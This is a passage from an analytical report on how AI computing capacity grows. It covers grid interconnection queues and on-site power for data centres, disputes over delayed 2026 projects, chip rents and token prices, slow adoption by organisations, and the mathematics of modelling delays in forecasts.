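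The requests still deserve some weight. The 44 gigawatts that qualified for Batch Zero is more than Oncor's system has ever carried. Of the more than 410 gigawatts in ERCOT's queue in April, Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 as "phantom" demand. The remaining 100 gigawatts or so is still more than Texas has ever used at once.

Dividing the capacity now running by the capacity now waiting also gives a poor estimate of the success rate, because most requests are too recent for anyone to have built the data centres. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT's slides, counts 3.9 gigawatts in operation in March 2026 against about 439 gigawatts requested, or 0.9 percent. A fair estimate would follow all the requests from a given year until developers had completed or withdrawn nearly all of them, roughly as Rand and colleagues do for power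 plants.

### Ways round the wait

Many developers generate electricity on site, often from natural gas. This avoids the grid queue, but Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, depending on the model. Developers can also use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it.

Permitting can also delay on-site power, as it did at a large campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. The campus was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026. The developers planned two separate gas power stations, each just under the pollution limit above which a stricter permit is required. State officials calculated that both stations could exceed the limit, received about 7,000 public comments and postponed their decision. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which pollute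 far less.

The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

A developer that wants to stay on the grid can ask for a flexible connection, which means agreeing to use less power when the local grid is overloaded. In Texas, such a user can get part of its power before the utility has finished all the upgrades. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about a tenth of its current peak, if the new users could cut their annual use by about 0.25 percent, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. The analysis covers the whole country,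 so it doesn't show that any particular substation has room.

Batteries make a flexible connection easier to accept. The site can charge them when the grid has power to spare and draw on them during a cut, so the chips keep running, but they can't power a site through cuts that last for days. ERCOT also gives credit for on-site generation, because a data centre that generates some of its own electricity needs less capacity on the transmission lines.

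Developers can also open data centres in phases, using the power they have while they wait for the rest. This makes forecasts harder to check, because lists of projects often give only the final size. For example, the developer CloudBurst plans a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, but intended to open only 50 megawatts of it in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that assumed all 1.2 gigawatts would open that year. Anyone using those estimates would have recorded more than a gigawatt as delayed, though the company had never planned to open it in 2026.

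### What earlier power is worth

Newkirk and colleagues calculated whether a developer should pay more for electricity to open sooner. They modelled data centres that train AI models on Nvidia H100 chips, at locations across the continental United States. Each site could use the grid, its own gas plant with diesel backup, or its own solar panels and batteries. The solar sites either converted their electricity to alternating current, which the grid uses, or kept it as direct current, which solar panels produce and chips use. All the options had to supply the same computing with the same reliability.

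For each option they added up two costs:

speed-adjusted cost = lifetime cost of electricity + value of the computing lost while waiting,

both per kilowatt-hour. The direct-current version was 18 percent cheaper than the alternating-current one, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. That implies a cost of about 41 cents, which is several times what large American users normally pay for grid electricity. Direct-current solar was rarely the cheapest option on electricity cost alone. But once the researchers included the lost computing, it was the cheapest in 85 percent of locations.

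In a rough calculation, 100,000 H100s that draw 100 megawatts on average and each earn $2 an hour would bring in about $1.75 billion a year. Paying an extra 30 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $260 million a year to the developer's costs, or about $3 billion over 25 years with future costs discounted at the study's rate of 7 percent. The developer therefore gains by paying more if the expensive electricity arrives at least 21 months sooner than cheaper electricity would.

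The best option therefore depends heavily on how long each one takes. When Newkirk and colleagues assumed that developers could get gas plants faster, the share of locations where direct-current solar was the best option fell from 85 to 55 percent. The choice also depends on whether the chips would sit idle during a delay. If a company can install them at another site that already has power, it loses much less money. In a chip shortage, the worldwide value of opening one site sooner is smaller still, because its chips have to come from somewhere else.

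The fastest example is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI says it built in 122 days in 2024. It began with 100,000 Nvidia chips, about the size of the site in the calculation above. xAI started with an existing industrial building and used mobile gas turbines while the local utility worked on a larger grid connection, so the 122 days leave out two of the slowest steps. The figure is a useful lower limit for a company with cash, chips and a suitable building, but it is not a good estimate of the time needed to build a data centre on empty land.

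### Did half of the 2026 data centres slip?

In 2026 analysts disagreed publicly about how many American data centres would open late. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned for that year to be delayed. It listed projects totalling about 12 gigawatts that were due to open in 2026, and found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article on April 1, and within days other outlets reported that developers had cancelled or delayed half of the year's data centres.

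Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that, over six months, SemiAnalysis's own estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for data centres that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for space that other firms build and rent out. SemiAnalysis puts little weight on announcements and treats a project as serious once it has at least two of three things: secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. It also uses satellite images to check building work. By its count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, so it thinks Sightline missed much of the building work.

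The two firms' headline claims are compatible. Suppose developers announce 12 gigawatts for a given year, and an analyst forecasts that only 7 will open. If 7 gigawatts open, 42 percent of the announced capacity has slipped, but the analyst has no reason to change the forecast. The firms do, however, disagree about how much capacity was under construction in early 2026.

An unchanged forecast may still be wrong, because the forecaster may have been slow to notice delays. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to defend them. But it says it has caught delays early, and that it warned clients about a late site in Denton, Texas, before the tenant, CoreWeave, reported its results for the third quarter of 2025.

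Epoch AI had argued more broadly in December 2025 that power holds back AI less than most people think. It examined whether the United States could find enough electricity for AI and did not count late projects. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can pay far more than usual for gas turbines, solar panels or batteries. Newkirk and colleagues' results support this, because the expensive option was the better choice in most of their locations.

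In early December 2026 it was too soon to count all of the year's openings, but the results for some projects were fairly clear. Energy Abundance had promised 300 megawatts in 2026 at its Data City campus in Texas, but satellite images from the first half of the year showed no sign of work. By June, CloudBurst hadn't started building the shell for the first 50 megawatts it hoped to open by the end of the year. Oracle's New Mexico campus will miss its original date by at least several months, and probably by years.

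These cases support Sightline's view that many announced dates would slip. Most of them also fit SemiAnalysis's explanation, since Data City and CloudBurst were early-stage projects that a careful forecaster would not have counted for 2026 anyway. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said speculation by developers had inflated the queues, "especially in ERCOT". His remark is more believable because it goes against the interest of Vistra, which gains when people expect high demand for electricity.

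The New Mexico campus is harder for SemiAnalysis to explain away, because it had a wealthy customer and a detailed plan. It is also the clearest problem for Epoch AI's argument, because Oracle could afford turbines, fuel cells and a pipeline but couldn't pay to speed up the reviews. That argument is strongest for sites like Colossus, where the building and the gas supply already exist.

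## How new computing capacity reaches prices and users

The first servers with a new chip join a large fleet of older ones. The new chip may do a computation for half the cost, but the average cost across the fleet barely falls until the new chips do a large share of the work. Providers may still not lower their prices, and people may not change how they work even if prices fall.

### Fast growth shortens the wait

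Suppose a fleet's total computing power multiplies by G each year, every chip bought from today is the new type, and nobody retires an old one. After t years,

new chips' share of computing power = 1 − G^(−t).

The table compares a fleet that grows 2.5 times a year with one that grows 20 percent a year. The new chip halves the cost of a computation, and the average cost starts at 100.

| Years since the new chip arrived | New share, growing 2.5 times | Average cost | New share, growing 20 percent | Average cost |
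|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70 | 17% | 92 |
| 2 | 84% | 58 | 31% | 85 |
| 3 | 94% | 53 | 42% | 79 |

If no old chips are retired, new chips supply half of a fleet's computing power once the fleet has doubled, which takes nine months in the fast fleet and 3.8 years in the slow one. Retiring old chips shortens this time much more when growth is slow. If owners scrap a sixth of the old chips each year and total growth stays the same, the slow fleet reaches that point in 1.9 years instead of 3.8, while the fast one reaches it only about six weeks sooner.

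The H100 spread about as quickly as this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's quarterly sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, including the versions made for China. By the middle of 2023, nine months after the H100 reached full production, the H100 generation made up half of the computing power Nvidia had sold across the two generations since the start of 2022. It made up only a quarter of the chips, because each H100 does about three times as much computation as an A100. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $12,000 for an A100 and $25,000 for an H100, a unit of computing power cost about a third less on an H100, so the average purchase cost per unit across both generations had fallen by about a sixth. The true fall was smaller, because the count leaves out A100s sold before 2022.

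In 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, the computing power added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 figures. Growth has since slowed to 2.5 times a year, the rate used in the table. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter.

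Those growth rates are for new chips, and when they fall, growth in the installed stock slows later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If additions grow 2.5 times a year from 2026, the stock will still grow about 2.7 times that year, and its growth will come close to 2.5 times only after another year or two.

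Fast growth also makes installation delays more important. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. A two-quarter lag therefore makes the working fleet 40 percent smaller than total sales. If the fleet were growing 20 percent a year, the same lag would make it only 9 percent smaller.

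The true lag is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes the chip, which may be well before a cloud company receives the finished server.

Raw computing power can also be a poor measure of what the fleet can do. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, because Epoch AI's measure for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips. These matter because a model writes its output one small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch a lot of data from memory for each piece. A forecaster who assumed that agent capacity grew in line with arithmetic would have underestimated it by more than 40 percent after one year.

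### Why rents rose while chips improved

The average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is faster than the long-run rate of about 30 percent. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. A forecast based on the average growth rate would have shown costs falling in early 2024, when performance per dollar was barely improving.

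The hourly price of renting an AI chip nevertheless rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even the H100, by then an old chip, went from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, in the month to September 7, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were apparently renting H100s instead.

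In a shortage, the rent depends on what customers will pay, which can be far above the owner's cost. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page from the data company Silicon Data lists the rent of an H100 at $3.10 an hour in late November. At that rate, an H100 bought for $25,000 and rented out around the clock would earn back its purchase price in 11 months. The owner also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity, so the real payback time is longer, but rents could still fall a long way before the owner would switch the chip off.

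Silicon Data puts the price of the newer B200 at $6.94 an hour, 2.2 times the price of the H100. The B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so customers pay nearly the same for a given amount of arithmetic on either chip, even though the arithmetic costs less to produce on the B200. The newer chip lowers the fleet's average cost immediately, but chipmakers and owners keep the saving until there is enough capacity that they have to compete for customers.

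Different sources give different rents for the same chip. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions with a sample of 36 advertised prices, whose median was almost 30 percent higher at $3.53. The October transaction index is also a sixth below Ornn's September figure from six weeks earlier, but the two series may cover different deals, so the difference may not reflect a fall in rents.

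Reports also disagreed about the direction of rents in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. But Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, found prices fairly stable in early December. On Ornn, the hourly rent for a B200 had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. SemiAnalysis showed a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62.

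New restrictions on serving Chinese users may explain much of the disagreement. Cloud companies that lost Chinese customers suddenly had chips to rent to others. The head of one such company guessed this might free about a gigawatt of computing, which he thought was too little to cause a serious glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off dip in the on-demand market when the rules came in. So some sellers probably had unsold servers while average rents held up. Three months of rising prices are better evidence of the trend than a few weeks of surplus, though a real downturn would also begin with a surplus.

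Most large users won't notice such changes in rents at once, because they rent under long contracts. If contracts last three years and expire evenly over time, a 30 percent rise in rents on new contracts adds only about 10 percent to the average rent after a year. A fall in rents would also take time to reach these users.

### Cheaper answers without new chips

Most people buy AI by subscription or by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. One reason is that developers can get the same answer from a smaller model, or serve more users from the same chip. These improvements work on existing machines and reach every customer as soon as the developer installs them.

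Prices had already been falling, mostly for reasons other than better hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though new chips offered little extra value for most of that period. Even if performance per dollar had doubled across all the chips in use, software and competition between sellers would still have accounted for a fall of fivefold or more.

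These price falls apply to a fixed level of ability, so a user who always wants the best model may not see one. Silicon Data's index instead averages what customers pay for a million tokens across more than 300 models, weighted by use. The average fell from 79 cents to 65 cents in the week to November 21, 2026. Changes in hardware could not have caused that drop, since a fleet that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by less than 2 percent a week.

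The index can fall even if no seller cuts a price. Suppose customers use two models, one at $2 per million tokens and the other at 20 cents. If the expensive model's share of tokens drops from 40 to 25 percent, the average customers pay per million tokens falls from 92 cents to 65.

Customers care about the price of a finished task, which can rise while tokens get cheaper. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. The talk attributes rising bills to demand for larger models, the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer, and agents that may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task takes 50 turns of the same length instead of one, the task costs five times as much.

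In a May 2026 demonstration, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, using 2.6 billion tokens that cost $916.92, or about 35 cents per million. But Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors noted in a critique in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The full cost of the project was higher than the token bill because it included the work of writing the prompt and any earlier trial runs, neither of which Google reported.

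The main series measure such different things that they can all be right at once.

| Series | Recent figure | What it holds constant | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at fixed performance, Epoch AI | Falls 9 to 900 times a year | Performance on a given test | Model, software, chip |
| Token index, Silicon Data | $0.65 per million tokens, November 21, 2026 | Quantity of text, with adjustments for the type of use | Which models customers choose |
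| H100 rent, Silicon Data | $3.10 an hour, late November 2026 | The chip | Scarcity, and the software running on the chip |
| B200 rent, Ornn | $8.92 an hour, early December 2026 | The chip | Scarcity, and the software running on the chip |
| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI | Up 49 percent a year since 2023 | Spending, in 2025 dollars | Which chips companies buy |

The best starting point for forecasting what a company will pay to automate a task is the cost per token at a fixed level of performance, multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs. Chip rents are more useful for forecasting a data centre's income.

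### Four meanings of adoption

Adopting AI can mean trying it, using it regularly, reorganising work around it, or producing more with it. Each stage can take years longer than the one before, and surveys often measure only the first two.

The early stages of adoption can go quickly, as they did in mathematics. In April 2026, authors acknowledged using AI in 4 percent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review). By August the share was 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in only 6 percent of papers. In biology, authors acknowledged using a language model in 17 percent of preprints. Some of the rise in mathematics may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in four months. The increase was also much too fast for new fabs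 or data centres to have caused it, so better models are a likelier explanation.

In McKinsey's 2026 figures, nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI, but an organisation counts even if just one department uses it. Outside the high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned workflows, which is the best recent evidence on reorganised work. Most organisations that use AI have apparently added it to their old ways of working.

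Measured productivity is output per hour worked, or output compared with all the inputs used to make it. By May 2026, AI had had no obvious effect on the American economy as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. A large gain in a small industry would not show up in these statistics, and they can't show what growth would have been without AI.

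Workers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, so asking them is no substitute for measuring output. Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research organisation METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with surveys of time saved.

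### The case for a long lag

The electric motor is the classic example of slow adoption. The economist Paul David described its history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), at a time when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached half about two decades later. The big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

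Factories had been designed around steam. One large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Buildings had several floors so that all the machines could be close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

Once each machine had its own small motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and it made no sense to demolish an old one that still worked well. The stock effect applied here too, because factories were replaced slowly. If the number of factories grows 3 percent a year and owners scrap 3 percent of the old ones each year, new designs take almost twelve years to make up half the total,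 even if every new factory uses them from the first day.

David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Reorganisation was only one cause of the delay, because electricity didn't become much cheaper relative to other goods until the 1910s, as utilities built larger power stations and connected their networks. The case is therefore stronger evidence for long lags in general than for the idea that organisations always cause them.

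Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why measured productivity can dip and then climb, roughly tracing a J, after firms adopt a major new technology. The firms spend time on training and redesigning their work. National statistics count that time as an input but mostly don't count the resulting knowledge as an output, so they understate productivity growth at first. Later, when the firms use the knowledge to produce more, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

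Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign the work for two years, and output falls to 90 units a year. Measured productivity falls 10 percent, although the ten workers are building something valuable. When they return, the new methods let all 100 workers make 115 units a year. The firm has lost 20 units and now gains 15 a year, so it recovers the loss in 16 months, more than three years after the redesign began. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting this kind of hidden investment in computers and software would have raised the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent.

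The J-curve is hard to use for forecasting because weak productivity figures could mean either that firms are making investments that will pay off later or that AI isn't doing much for them. A forecaster can look for signs of investment, such as staff hours spent on redesign and training. The McKinsey result suggests that many firms had barely begun this work by mid-2026, which would put their gains further away.

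The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan apply a similar argument to AI. Before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. In November 2026, they restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

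Coding fits this view least well, because people using AI for coding didn't wait decades to reorganise. Demand for AI grew very quickly in early 2026, especially for coding and agents. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. It also reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month.

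Programmers had some unusual advantages, though. A programmer can often start using an agent without anyone else changing how they work, and can run the code to check that it works. The same is largely true of a mathematician working on a proof. Kapoor and Narayanan also think misuse can spread faster than useful applications, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The November essay also describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their argument is therefore strongest for work that involves many people, such as running a hospital, and is a poor guide to what one person with a computer can do.

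### Which uses wait for hardware

Whether hardware limits a particular use of AI depends on how much computing that use needs. Someone who asks an AI model 20 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens each, uses about 15 million tokens a year. At Silicon Data's average price, those tokens cost less than $10. Halving the price would save the user under $5 a year, so cheaper chips will make almost no difference to whether this person uses AI.

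Google's operating system would have cost about $1,700 at the same average price. A company that ran one job of that size every day would spend more than $600,000 a year and would care a great deal if the price halved. Fifteen thousand such jobs a day would use about as many tokens as a billion people each asking 20 questions. This comparison is rough, because some models need far more computing per token than others, but it suggests that heavy use by agents, rather than growth in the number of people who chat with AI, will determine how long capacity stays short.

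Even heavy use can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a while, if chips are moved from other uses. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped developers of leading models together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. In 2026 Anthropic added the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, without adding to the world's capacity, by renting all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis.

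OpenAI and Anthropic cannot expand their computing capacity faster than the world total indefinitely. If together they start with a fifth of the world's computing and quadruple it each year while the total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Some kinds of use would reach the limit much sooner. Spending that doubles every month grows about 4,000 times in a year, and no plausible combination of new chips, better software and borrowed capacity could keep up for that long.

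In 2026, more chips wouldn't have helped most organisations redesign their work much faster, because managers still had to decide what to change, train people and find out what went wrong. Hardware may become a larger obstacle later. Once a firm has rebuilt its work around agents, it uses far more computing than when a few employees asked questions. If many firms reach that point at the same time, they will need capacity that chipmakers and utilities would have had to start building years before.

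## Calculating with delays in a forecast

To estimate when new computing capacity will open, a forecaster has to combine the times for chips, buildings and power. The times add up when one step can't start until another ends, but if steps run at the same time, the project finishes when the slowest one does. The scarcest input limits how much capacity can open.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a developer orders everything for a new data centre on the same day. The chips take 12 months to arrive, the building takes 20 and the grid connection takes 48. Engineers then need 3 months to commission the site, which means testing the equipment and bringing the servers into use. The project finishes after

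max(12, 20, 48) + 3 = 51 months.

If the developer generates its own power instead, and that takes 24 months, the project finishes after

max(12, 20, 24) + 3 = 27 months.

Getting the chips in 6 months instead of 12 would not change either date. With the grid connection, the developer could order the chips in month 36 and still open on time. Ordering them at the start would leave them in storage for three years while newer chips came out.

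These times are illustrative, and both power figures may be optimistic. Many grid connections take longer than 48 months, and Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that gas turbine makers have full order books for the next three years. A developer who had to wait 36 months for a turbine would finish in month 39.

Speeding up the slowest step helps only until another step becomes the slowest. If on-site power took 18 months instead of 24, the project would finish only four months sooner, in month 23, because the building would still take 20 months.

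Real steps don't have exact durations, and uncertainty makes parallel steps riskier than they look. If chips, building and power each have a 70 percent chance of being ready by a certain date, and the three are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 percent.

To have a 70 percent chance of opening on time, the developer would need each input to have a chance of about 89 percent.

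In practice the inputs aren't independent. A shortage of electricians can delay both the building and the power supply, which makes it more likely that the inputs are either all ready or all late. The chance of opening on time would be 70 percent if the inputs were always all ready or all late, and 10 percent if no two were ever late together. A forecaster who knows only the three separate chances can't narrow the range between 10 and 70 percent.

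Using average durations also produces dates that are too early when several inputs must all be ready. If three independent inputs are each equally likely to take any time between 12 and 36 months, each takes 24 months on average, but the slowest of the three takes 30 on average. The chance that all three are ready by month 24 is one in eight. Adding more parallel inputs widens the gap.

A forecast needs to apply the rule about the scarcest input year by year. Suppose chipmakers can equip 8 gigawatts of data centers in 2027 and another 8 in 2028, while the grid can power 4 new gigawatts in 2027 and 12 in 2028. Only 4 gigawatts can open in 2027, and half of that year's chips have to wait until 2028. The two-year totals don't show this delay, because over both years there is enough of each input for 16 gigawatts.

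### The shape of a delay

A forecast for many projects also needs to specify how arrivals spread around the average delay. The simplest spread comes from a single-stage delay, also called an exponential or first-order delay. Albin (1998), in *Generic Structures*, a teaching paper from MIT, defines it with the equation

arrivals per year = amount on order ÷ average delay.

If a company has 300 servers on order and the average delay is three years, servers arrive at a rate of 100 a year. When 150 are left, the rate is 50 a year. For a batch ordered on one day, the share that has arrived after t years with an average delay of D is

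1 − e^(−t ÷ D).

A delay with several stages passes each order through a chain of these single-stage delays. With n stages, each takes D ÷ n on average. If x = n × t ÷ D, the share that has arrived is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x² ÷ 2 + … + x^(n−1) ÷ (n−1)!).

With three stages and a three-year average, x is the number of years. The share of a batch that has arrived after one year is 1 − e^(−1) × 2.5, or 8 percent. The table shows this share under four delays that all average three years.

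| Years since the order | Single stage | Three stages | 18-month minimum, then three stages | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| 4 | 74% | 76% | 88% | 100% |
| 6 | 86% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

The single-stage delay describes construction poorly. It implies that a fab ordered last week is as likely to open next month as one ordered two years ago. It also leaves 14 percent of the batch unfinished after six years.

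Modelling a delay as several stages is more realistic than using one, because a project has to get through all of them. *Generalizations of the 'Linear Chain Trick'* (2018) explains that the total time is the sum of separate random waits, one for each stage. The waits are unlikely to be all very short or all very long, so more arrivals fall near the average. According to *Time Is Of The Essence* (2020), the standard deviation of the total is the average divided by the square root of the number of stages. For an average delay of three years, the standard deviation is 3 years with one stage and 1.7 years with three. As the number of stages grows, the spread shrinks towards zero and the delay approaches a fixed length.

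Even a three-stage delay has 8 percent of fabs opening within a year of the order, which is hard to believe. A better delay for construction has a minimum time before any fab opens, followed by a spread of opening times. *A distributed-delay model for the El Niño Southern Oscillation* (2026) uses this kind of delay in a climate model and shows how to simulate it with one fixed delay and a chain of stages. The column with an 18-month minimum uses that method.

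To choose the number of stages, a forecaster can use records of completed projects. Hamilton, in *Estimating Lengths and Orders of Delays in System Dynamics Models*, gives the formula

number of stages ≈ average² ÷ variance.

If projects took 36 months on average with a standard deviation of 18, the answer is 36² ÷ 18² = 4. The records have to include the slow projects, or both the average and the standard deviation will be too small.

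Forecasters can sometimes estimate the shape from totals when no one has recorded individual projects. Hamilton describes a study by the economist Shirley Almon of how quickly large American manufacturers spent the money they had approved for investment between 1953 and 1961. About 5 percent of the spending came in the quarter of approval, and spending peaked about a year later. The average lag was about 3.5 quarters (Hamilton writes years, apparently by mistake, since the data were quarterly). By the formula above, Almon's pattern corresponds to three or four stages. This evidence is old and concerns ordinary factories, but it is another reason to doubt the single-stage shape for investment.

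Asking experts how long a delay will last is less reliable. In 1971 the common view was that most of the effects of a major change in exchange rates would appear within two years. Later research that Hamilton cites found that they took about five years. The average delay in that research was only 2.8 years, so it also matters whether an expert is giving the average delay or the time until the full effect.

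Real stages rarely have equal lengths. If a fab needs six months for permits, two years for construction and six months to ramp up, and each of these is a single-stage delay, the total still averages three years. But because construction takes much longer than the other stages, the total spreads out as much as a three-year delay with only two equal stages. *An efficient and flexible generalization of transit compartment models* (2026) describes a way to set the average and the spread separately without adding parameters, so forecasters don't have to guess the length of every stage.

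Hamilton advises checking whether the shape of a delay changes the forecast before spending much effort on estimating that shape, since many models are insensitive to it. The shape often makes little difference when the quantity being forecast grows slowly.

### Delays and growth

Suppose orders for AI chips grow 2.5 times a year and each order arrives exactly two years later. The chips that arrive today come from orders placed two years ago, when orders were 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times smaller. A forecaster who ignores the delay and treats today's orders as today's arrivals will overstate arrivals 6.25 times. If orders grow G times a year and the fixed delay is D years,

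orders ÷ arrivals = G^D.

The error is smaller with a single-stage delay because some orders arrive early, and the most recent orders are the largest. To calculate it, let S be the amount on order and g the natural logarithm of G, which is 0.916 when G is 2.5. Once growth has been steady for some time, S grows at the same rate as orders. New orders therefore have to replace what arrives, S ÷ D, and also enlarge the amount on order by g × S:

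orders = S ÷ D + g × S.

Arrivals are S ÷ D, so

orders ÷ arrivals = 1 + g × D = 1 + 0.916 × 2 = 2.8.

With n stages, each stage reduces the flow by a factor of 1 + g × D ÷ n, so the overall ratio is (1 + g × D ÷ n)^n. The table gives the ratio for a two-year delay at two rates of growth.

| Growth in orders | Single stage | Three stages | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent a year | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
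| 2.5 times a year | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.25 |

At 20 percent growth, Hamilton's advice holds and the shape of the delay barely matters. But at AI's recent growth rate, a forecaster who models a fixed delay as a single-stage delay will overstate arrivals by more than a factor of two, even if the average delay is exactly right.

In each case the ratio of orders to arrivals stays constant, so arrivals grow at the same rate as orders, but the growth curve shifts to a later date. A fixed delay of two years shifts the curve by two years. A single-stage delay with the same average shifts it by only 1.1 years, and a three-stage delay by 1.6 years. Because a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, a lasting slowdown in the growth of arrivals means that either growth in orders slowed earlier or the delay is getting longer.

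Fast growth also makes it easy to start a simulation with the wrong number of orders in progress. Suppose orders run at 100 a year and grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, with a two-year, three-stage delay. About 83 orders should already be in progress when the simulation begins. *DelayN*, a ready-made delay in the Business Simulation Library, starts empty by default, which would produce an artificial shortage in the first years. Its steady-state setting multiplies current orders by the average delay, so it starts with 200. That is correct for constant orders, but here it would make the first arrivals about four times as high as they should be.

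A delay that gets longer as the industry grows does reduce the growth rate. Suppose the delay lengthens by d years every year, and orders arrive in the sequence in which customers placed them. Chips that arrive a year apart then come from orders placed only 1 − d years apart, so

yearly growth in arrivals = G^(1 − d).

If every doubling of yearly arrivals adds three months to the wait, and arrivals double about once a year, then d is 0.25. Arrivals then grow by a factor of 2.5^0.75 ≈ 2.0 a year instead of 2.5. After five years, they have grown about 31-fold, compared with 98-fold if the delay were constant.

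The median wait for American power plants lengthened in this way, by about two months a year between 2015 and 2024. If the wait for data-centre power lengthened at that pace and requests grew 2.5 times a year, openings would grow about 2.1 times a year. While waits are getting shorter, openings grow faster than requests.

This assumes that orders grow independently of how quickly capacity opens. If companies pay for new orders with income from capacity that has already opened, even a constant delay lowers the growth rate. Suppose each gigawatt that opens earns enough to order 2.5 more. With a one-year delay, openings grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. With a two-year delay, they grow by a factor of 2.5 every two years, or about 1.6 a year. AI companies' orders depend only partly on income from open capacity, because investors also fund orders in expectation of future income.

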